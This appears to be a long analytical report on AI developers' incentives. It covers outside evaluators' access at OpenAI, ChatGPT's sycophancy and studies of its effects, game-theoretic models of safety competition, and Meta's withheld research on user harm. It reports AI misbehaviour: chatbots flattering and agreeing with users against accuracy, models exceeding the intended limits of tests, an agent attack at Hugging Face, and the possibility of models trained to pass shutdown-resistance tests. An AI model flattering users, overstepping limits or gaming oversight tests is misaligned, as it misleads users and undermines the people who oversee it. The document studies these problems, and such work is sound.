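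METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose what to investigate within the access OpenAI has agreed to. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion. Transluce will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. That study could be the most awkward for the company. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

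The next table compares the main arrangements of 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Length | Does the developer pay? | Can the evaluator tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (METR) | Best internal models and some private information at four developers | Three weeks for one researcher inside Anthropic | No | Unclear |
| Pilot at OpenAI (METR and Redwood) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Three weeks | No payment to METR | No |
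| Hugging Face investigation (METR, with a Redwood researcher) | Evidence of what the agents did | Six days on site | No | Yes |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Similar to an employee's | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Four months | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
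| OpenAI and METR | Versions and records of the largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | No, apart from possible credits | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's safety tests after training | Into 2027 if the second study goes ahead | No, apart from possible credits | Unclear |

Independent money is not enough to secure independent findings. METR does not have the best disclosure terms in the table, and Apollo, which OpenAI pays, can tell readers more about redactions than METR could in the pilot. The change in public pressure may explain this better than the source of the money. The pilot began more than seven weeks before Altman's promise, while Apollo's agreement came after it. By then OpenAI had also signed a voluntary White House accord that called for outside evaluators, and in the week of the announcement California sued the company over incidents that included the Hugging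 Face attack. A handful of contracts can't prove this explanation, but a refusal in November would clearly have harmed OpenAI more than one in July.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic, which had offered evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. A safety committee that reports to the board of the OpenAI Foundation will also see the evaluators' full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. This is useful if managers are reluctant to pass on bad news, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

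### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two main reasons for these limits. One is that an evaluator's staff might take trade secrets to a rival. Training methods are worth a great deal of money, and an evaluator may work with several competing developers in the same year. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only researchers who work directly on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make careless leaks less likely, but researchers who change jobs will still remember valuable ideas they have learned.

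The other reason is security. Evaluators often test models with some of the safeguards switched off to find out the worst the models could do. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Anthropic, which had similar trouble, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation testing unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

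Critics do not deny these dangers, but want developers to have less say over how to deal with them. Apollo argues that an independent evaluator needs the same access as an employee, even to records that the developer would rather hide. Apollo also wants the right to share its findings with a suitable outside audience when the developer objects. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, says access to training data matters. For example, a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, but only its training data can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

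Security is a good reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR and Redwood did in the pilot, but a poor reason to limit what they can see there. Keeping tests inside the company also does not make them safe, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

Trade secrets can justify removing a training method from a public report, but not stopping the evaluator from saying whether the removal affected its conclusions, since such a statement gives a competitor almost nothing to copy. In February, Anthropic let METR publicly judge the company's redactions, so developers can accept a rule allowing this in at least some cases.

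### Evaluators that sell their services

Some evaluators easily find customers. LMArena uses feedback from millions of people to measure how well AI models perform, and sells evaluations to developers and other businesses. Less than four months after it launched this service, its sales were running at more than $30 million a year, according to LMArena (2026). That is more than twice what METR received in 2024. In January, investors put $150 million into LMArena at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks in particular industries, raised $40 million in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

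These companies mostly sell work that makes money for developers, such as tests that help a developer win more law firms as customers. Their success is weak evidence of whether developers would pay someone to look for signs that they are losing control of their agents.

Goodfire is harder to classify. It can help OpenAI catch unwanted behaviour during training, which is safety work but may also improve OpenAI's product. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

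All these companies have customers to keep. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" if it published an unfavourable report. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, publishing a report that ends the relationship would cost it $10 million. A larger grant from donors to another evaluator would not reduce that loss.

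METR would lose no fees if developers shut it out after a harsh report, which is an advantage. However, donors support METR partly because it can see things inside developers that other people can't. If several developers shut it out, METR could still study public models, but some of its donors might decide that their money would do more good elsewhere.

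## Flattery in ChatGPT and the cost of fixing it

An evaluator can tell a developer about a fault in its product, but the developer decides whether to fix it, and customers may like the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to praise its users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Reducing sycophancy seems to conflict with developers' profits, because the people who tried the update before its release preferred it. But many others complained as soon as it came out, so it is unclear how much profit a fix would cost.

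### How the update got through testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains an update. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

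A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose that a user asks about a bad business plan and the model writes two replies, which OpenAI scores out of 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Main score | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favours the flattering reply once user approval counts for more than about 29%. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

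OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update and the company compared their reactions and usage with other people's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

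The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

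### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that OpenAI had A/B tested several versions of the update. One advantage of the winner, known inside the company as HH, was that users were more likely to return to it every day. OpenAI's own report mentioned this only in general terms. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

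The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released a popular product with a fault that some of its staff had already identified, which is harder to excuse than a gap in its tests. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022.

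The withdrawal was only a partial fix. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have removed improvements in mathematics, science and coding, which would have been a real loss for the users who relied on them and not just a transfer of profit to a rival.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users, who already numbered in the hundreds of millions, by 5% before the end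 of the year.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company treats returning users as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. People may return to a product because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it, and a count of daily users can't separate the two. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used the chatbot more, but either way heavier daily use was a poor sign that ChatGPT was doing people good.

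The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and some families have sued. These cases do not show how often flattery causes such a crisis, or whether these people would have had one without it.

### Experiments on advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence on flattery and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

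Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply from a chatbot that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one, on ratings from 1 to 7.

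| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Intention to use the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Flattery changed what people did as well as how they rated themselves. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who used the critical chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the flattering one. But participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and thought its replies were better.

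The effects were smaller in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. The comparison also exaggerates what a developer would lose by reducing flattery, because no developer would sell the critical chatbot. Its instructions, quoted in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants' intention to return was 13% higher with the flattering chatbot than with this one, which doesn't mean that a balanced chatbot would lose 13% of its users.

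### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from their critical chatbot making people humbler.

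The flattering chatbot did have drawbacks over a longer period. In a trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

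People still preferred flattery in a fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose it were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

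These chatbots all ran on a version of GPT-4o from 2024. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two told it to flatter (mildly or strongly), and the default didn't specify a style. When a user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with the default and 8.7% with the strong flattery instructions.

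About 400 people then used one of the four versions, half to discuss political questions and half to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the default. With only about 50 people for each version in each task, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. But if their result holds more widely, a developer could lose by making today's default less flattering and would gain nothing by making it more so.

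The evidence on harm is less consistent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical user. Suppose someone tries to guess a hidden rule about sequences of numbers and asks a chatbot for examples. If the chatbot picks only examples that fit the guess, each one seems to support it, and the user grows more confident without getting closer to the rule. Random examples would include some that fit the true rule but contradict the guess. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average across a range of tasks. One possible reason is that even a flattering chatbot may mention things the user hadn't considered.

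### Whether flattery pays in the long run

If flattery eventually drives customers away, developers need no outside pressure to reduce it. The April withdrawal is the best evidence for this view. Users mocked the new version within hours, and OpenAI dropped it even though it had won the company's own test of user preference.

Experiments suggest that customers trust and use a chatbot less when they notice that it flatters them. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with the help of a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell, while the trust of people with an ordinary chatbot rose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who regard flattery as a deliberate trick to keep them engaged, a view that is unlikely to help a developer's reputation.

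Agreement can be much harder to notice than praise. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the two separately with 224 people. When a chatbot complimented users and also shifted its opinions towards theirs, they found it less authentic and trusted it less. When a chatbot with a neutral tone shifted its opinions in the same way, they trusted it more. A developer that listened only to complaints would therefore remove the compliments and keep the agreement. OpenAI's partial withdrawal in April had a similar result, because it removed the version that users were mocking and restored one that Altman also considered too sycophantic.

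Businesses are more likely than consumers to object to hidden agreement. If a customer wrongly insists that a ticket is refundable and the travel agency's chatbot gives in, the agency pays for the mistake, so it has good reason to want something like the accuracy-first version that Naveed and Fain tested. A person who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out that the advice was bad. But a developer can sell a blunt model to businesses and an agreeable one to the public, so pressure from businesses won't necessarily protect consumers.

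OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not help much with personal advice. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better understood than the other participants at the start, and the gap widened during the trial. Users might still tire of flattery after a year, but there is no sign of that so far.

Obvious flattery loses more customers than it attracts, so reducing it is probably not conflicting work, but reducing quiet agreement in personal conversations probably is. The cost *c* of such a fix can be tiny, since Naveed and Fain greatly improved a model's accuracy under pressure just by changing its instructions. The deterrent is the lost profit *l*. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is, and Turley's memo is only indirect evidence, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and rivals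 were improving too. The companies could measure *l* fairly well by giving a random sample of users a less agreeable version for six months and publishing how many stayed.

### Why one developer hesitates to act alone

The lost profit also depends on what rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Responsible development takes time and money, may make a product perform worse, and may mean not selling something lucrative. Customers would reward a safer product if they could recognise it, but they often can't. Each company may then take more risk than it would like because it expects to fall behind the others otherwise.

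An invented example with two developers shows how this applies to flattery. If the first developer makes its chatbot less agreeable and the second does not, the first loses 8 million users, of whom 6 million go to the second and 2 million stop using chatbots for advice. If both act, each loses only the 2 million. Acting also spares a developer some complaints and bad publicity, which it values as much as 3 million users. The table shows the first developer's net result, in millions of users.

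| | Rival stays agreeable | Rival becomes less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays agreeable | 0 | +6 |
| Developer becomes less agreeable | −5 | +1 |

Each developer does better by staying agreeable, whatever its rival does, so both stay agreeable and get 0 when they could each have had the equivalent of 1 million users. A rule binding both would fix this, but it would need a penalty, because a developer that secretly broke it would get 6 million instead of 1 million. If the regulator caught one offender in four, the penalty would have to be worth more than 20 million users.

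A common rule would prevent only the losses to rivals. The two developers would still lose the 2 million people who stop using chatbots for advice, and both would oppose the rule if bad publicity cost them less than that. The public might want the rule anyway. It would also have to cover every chatbot that users could easily switch to, including those from foreign companies.

Askell and colleagues thought companies could sometimes cooperate without a rule. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another, when all gain a lot from it and would lose a lot without it, when a company that cooperates alone loses little, and when one that refuses gains little. The last two conditions are hard to meet for flattery, because users can easily switch from a chatbot that flatters them less to one that flatters them more. Trust is easier to establish, because any developer can test a rival's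 public model for sycophancy and see whether the rival has kept its word.

### When restricting resources makes AI less safe

Governments could also try to ease competition by limiting what developers can spend. Economists have studied this mainly for the race to build more capable AI. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms want to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe would hurt them all. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the danger rises. Firms may keep racing when they expect the outcome to be bad, because staying out would not protect them from a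 catastrophe caused by another firm.

In the model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may gain. This is less likely to work for flattery, which mainly harms the users of the chatbot that flatters them. If OpenAI promised a less agreeable ChatGPT, a rival that didn't follow could win more users without fearing a shared catastrophe.

In the model, restricting computing power or other resources can also reduce safety, especially when there are few firms. A firm with few resources may put most of them into keeping up with its competitors, whereas one with more can also work on safety. The researchers therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

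Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when cheaper computing helps. In their model each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Let *y* be the computing it spends on performance and *x* the computing it spends on safety. Its performance is

*p* = *By*^*β*

and the odds that it avoids a disaster are

*s* = *Ax*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

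*A* and *B* are constants, *α* and *β* measure how well computing turns into safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1, or 90%. The developer then buys four times as much computing for both safety and capability. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If *θ* is 1.5, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%, because the system's capability grows faster than the extra safety work can make up for. With identical developers, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example, and more likely when it is smaller. Nobody has measured *θ* for real AI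 systems, so a government that raised the price of computing would be guessing at both the direction and the size of the effect.

Subsidizing a single developer can also backfire. A small subsidy may bring the developer level with its rivals, and the closer race leads all of them to neglect safety. A very large one puts it so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, while helping one that is much more so usually makes it less likely. A government that rewards the most careful company could therefore increase the risk, since leading developers may not differ that much.

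Cheap computing would do even less about flattery. A developer with free chips would still lose the users who prefer an agreeable chatbot.

### What chatbot rules require

Most rules on companion chatbots deal with dangers other than flattery. California's law, signed in October 2025, requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. An operator that knows a user is a child must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. These duties may prevent serious harm, and the reminders may slightly reduce the time children spend with a chatbot. But none of them limits how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, so a developer can comply and still train its model on users' approval.

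Telling people they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them from flattery. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm, and suggest that regulators could require developers to test for it before release. If all developers had to publish their results on the same test, customers could compare their models. A limit on the sycophancy score would do more, because no developer could win users by exceeding it.

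Choosing the limit would be difficult. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general advice questions in the study, so a chatbot that never agreed would be giving bad advice too. Human judgements also vary between cultures, and those in the study came largely from an American online forum. Developers might learn to pass the test with replies that sound neutral, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often take such replies as approval.

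A rule would also have to specify whether users may switch the flattery back on. OpenAI already lets customers choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. If a limit applied only to the default setting, developers could still use flattery to compete for users willing to change it. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose the flattering AI. But banning the setting would take away something many adults want and that does most of them little measurable harm.

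## Meta's internal studies of harm to its users

Before a regulator can limit flattery by chatbots, someone has to measure how chatbots affect their users. The companies that sell chatbots have the best records for this research, but they may not like the results. The best-documented example of such a conflict comes from Meta. It concerns Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, and outsiders know about it mostly from leaks and lawsuits.

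### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out how the company's apps affect people. With help from the survey firm Nielsen, they planned to ask randomly chosen users to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with users who carried on as normal. They would combine surveys with records from the apps and from people's phones to look for effects on wellbeing, political polarisation, news reading and social life. Choosing people at random would show whether the apps caused any difference, which comparing heavy and light users can't do.

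*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a brief by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the brief, Meta began a research project with pilot tests, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. Meta then halted the project, explaining internally that bad press about Facebook had biased the participants' answers.

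Some employees doubted that press coverage explained the study's findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs and communications, asked whether it could account for the whole effect. A researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

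Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, he said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", and that it could not. An expectation effect is a change that people report because they expected it. For example, someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after leaving it, regardless of how the app affected them.

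Stone's objection is serious because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and a study can't hide this from them as a drug trial can with a dummy pill. The same problem affects published research, including a study by economists led by Hunt Allcott that reported a small improvement in wellbeing among people who left Facebook for four weeks. Meta could have reduced the problem by asking people beforehand what they expected, then checking whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. Companies often drop pilots that haven't worked, so ending this one does not prove bad faith, but Meta thereby avoided a larger study that might have confirmed the result.

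The school districts' lawyers also use the pilot to accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 the company told senators that it could not determine whether heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. The pilot is weak evidence against that answer, because the brief describes a study of users in general, not teenage girls. Meta's research on young people is better evidence. It includes a 2017 document that listed increased anxiety among the known negative effects of Facebook or social media on teenagers.

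### Research that Meta finished but did not publish

Meta continued to study its users after ending Project Mercury, a decision that may have been strategic ignorance. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. In 2023, after a legal dispute reached senior leaders, its researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. Early results suggested that 37% of them often used Instagram out of habit or without meaning to, and that 28% had trouble controlling their use. A survey of 60,000 people in 12 countries, half of them teenagers, found similar problems.

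The school districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study. They also quote a message from someone who did not want the study of American teenagers to have a cute acronym, because one would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

In 2021 a whistleblower gave Congress and the press Meta's 2019 surveys of teenagers. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram. Meta responded by publishing some of the slides with notes that played down the findings, and one of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus". Meta was right that surveys like these show teenagers' beliefs about Instagram rather than its effects on them. A randomized experiment like Project Mercury was the way to measure those effects.

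### The virtual-reality researchers

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said Meta made the researchers erase the evidence.

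Meta rejected the allegations and said they relied on selected documents that gave a false picture. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information they have collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent.

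The number of approved studies does not refute the accusation, because a company can approve 180 studies and still interfere with the few that matter most. The point about privacy is stronger, because a law that protects children's data can give a company a genuine reason, or a convenient excuse, not to learn what is happening to children. Lawmakers could remove the excuse by letting an approved outside body keep the evidence of what is happening to them.

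### The court cases of 2026

Several courts have since considered what Meta knew. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law, in part by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and its platforms' effects on children's mental health. The penalty was $375 million, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026).

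The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The jurors decided that the companies had designed their products negligently, known that the designs were dangerous and failed to warn people (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The damages came to $6 million. Meta has appealed, and maintains that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

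None of the school districts' cases has reached a verdict yet. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the lead case before trial in her *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*. Meta and the other companies then settled it in May on undisclosed terms, and about 1,200 similar cases remain, according to Associated Press' *Meta settles social media addiction case brought by rural Kentucky school district* (2026).

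A much larger settlement followed in August, eight days into a trial in which four states, representing a wider group, alleged that Meta had concealed the risks to young users. According to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, the states confronted the head of Instagram with his public praise for "Take a Break", a feature that only 1.8% of teenagers used, according to an internal document. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and to change its apps for users under 18. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed, which averages $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

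These outcomes show that a record of internal research can be expensive. Executives at other companies might conclude that they should warn the public when they find a danger, or that it is safer not to look for one. The outcomes don't settle why Meta ended Project Mercury.

### Why silence should make buyers suspicious

In theory, a company gains little by hiding bad results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten companies sell products with safety scores from 1 to 10. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, but buyers can't see the scores for themselves.

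If every company stays silent, buyers assume that each product has the average score, 5.5. Companies with scores of 6 or more then do better by proving them. Buyers now assume that the silent companies have scores between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 prove their scores too. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the company with 3 does the same, followed by the company with 2. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, no disclosure law would be necessary.

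Voluntary disclosure often fails because buyers don't know whether a company has any results to hide. Suppose that half of all products have a fault and that half of all companies have tested theirs. A safe product is worth 10 to a buyer and a faulty one is worth nothing. Of every 100 companies, 25 have tested and found their product safe, and they publish the result. The other 75 say nothing. Of these, 25 have found a fault and 50 have never tested, though half of those 50 have safe products. A silent company's product is therefore worth 3.3 on average. A company that knows its product is faulty can sell it for that price, because buyers can't distinguish it from a company that has never tested.

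Until the documents came out, the public did not know Project Mercury existed, so nobody could infer anything from Meta's silence about it. Unravelling also depends on buyers who notice a company's silence and can easily go elsewhere. A 14-year-old whose friends are all on Instagram cannot easily leave. When a product harms people who never chose it, their suspicions do not reduce the company's sales.

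### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law could require companies to publish their findings, but if publishing bad results loses them money, they have a reason not to look for them.

Suppose that a developer can test a chatbot for a hidden fault. The test costs 1 (again in millions of dollars) and has a 20% chance of finding the fault, which would cost the developer 50 once disclosed. A clean result earns it 5 in extra business. If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, its expected result from testing is

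0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −7

It does better by not testing. If it may stay silent, a bad result costs it nothing beyond the price of the test, and its expected result is

0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3

So it tests, and publishes only good news.

The example assumes that the test is always accurate, that a bad result never leaks, and that the developer cares only about its average profit and pays nothing for the harm the fault causes. It also assumes that buyers don't punish the developer for staying silent, either because they can't tell whether it has tested or because they don't think about it. Finally, it assumes that the developer doesn't fix a fault it keeps secret. If the developer did fix it, allowing silence would protect users much better than a disclosure law that stopped the developer from testing.

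A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They found that, for a given amount of information, compulsory disclosure is better because buyers can use what the company knows. But companies collect more information when they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall.

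Their answer changes if companies are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the harm their products cause even if they were not careless. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure then work equally well. Suppose the chatbot's fault would cause harm of 60 and cost 20 to fix. A developer that never tests has a 20% chance of owing 60, an expected cost of 12. A developer that tests and fixes any fault pays 1 for the test and has a 20% chance of paying another 20, an expected cost of 5, so skipping the test no longer saves money.

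Most lawsuits over design depend instead on negligence, meaning whether the company failed to take reasonable care. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) examines how this standard affects research. If a court considers only whether a company acted reasonably on what it knew, ignorance can be a defence. The incentive to investigate is much better if the court also treats a failure to investigate as negligent. Neither kind of liability works well unless victims can show what caused the harm, which is very difficult for depression or loneliness. They would need research like Project Mercury, and the company may be the only one able to do it.

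### How far AI developers resemble Meta

Meta and Google, which appear in these cases, also develop AI and have the same lawyers and executives for that work. But the evidence that AI developers hold back research that could damage them is weaker than the evidence about social media, and comes mostly from anonymous employees.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and that strategically valuable papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Most of this looks like an effort to protect its ideas from competitors, but one researcher said DeepMind had also stopped work that showed its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company did not block papers about security problems. DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

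OpenAI faced a similar accusation in December 2025, when Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm that AI might cause, such as lost jobs. Wired's sources said that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

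Research on jobs differs from Project Mercury because customers are unlikely to leave ChatGPT on learning that AI may replace clerks. OpenAI would instead lose profit through the reactions of politicians and regulators. A researcher whose paper keeps coming back for another review may find it hard to tell whether the company is worried about losing customers or about those reactions.

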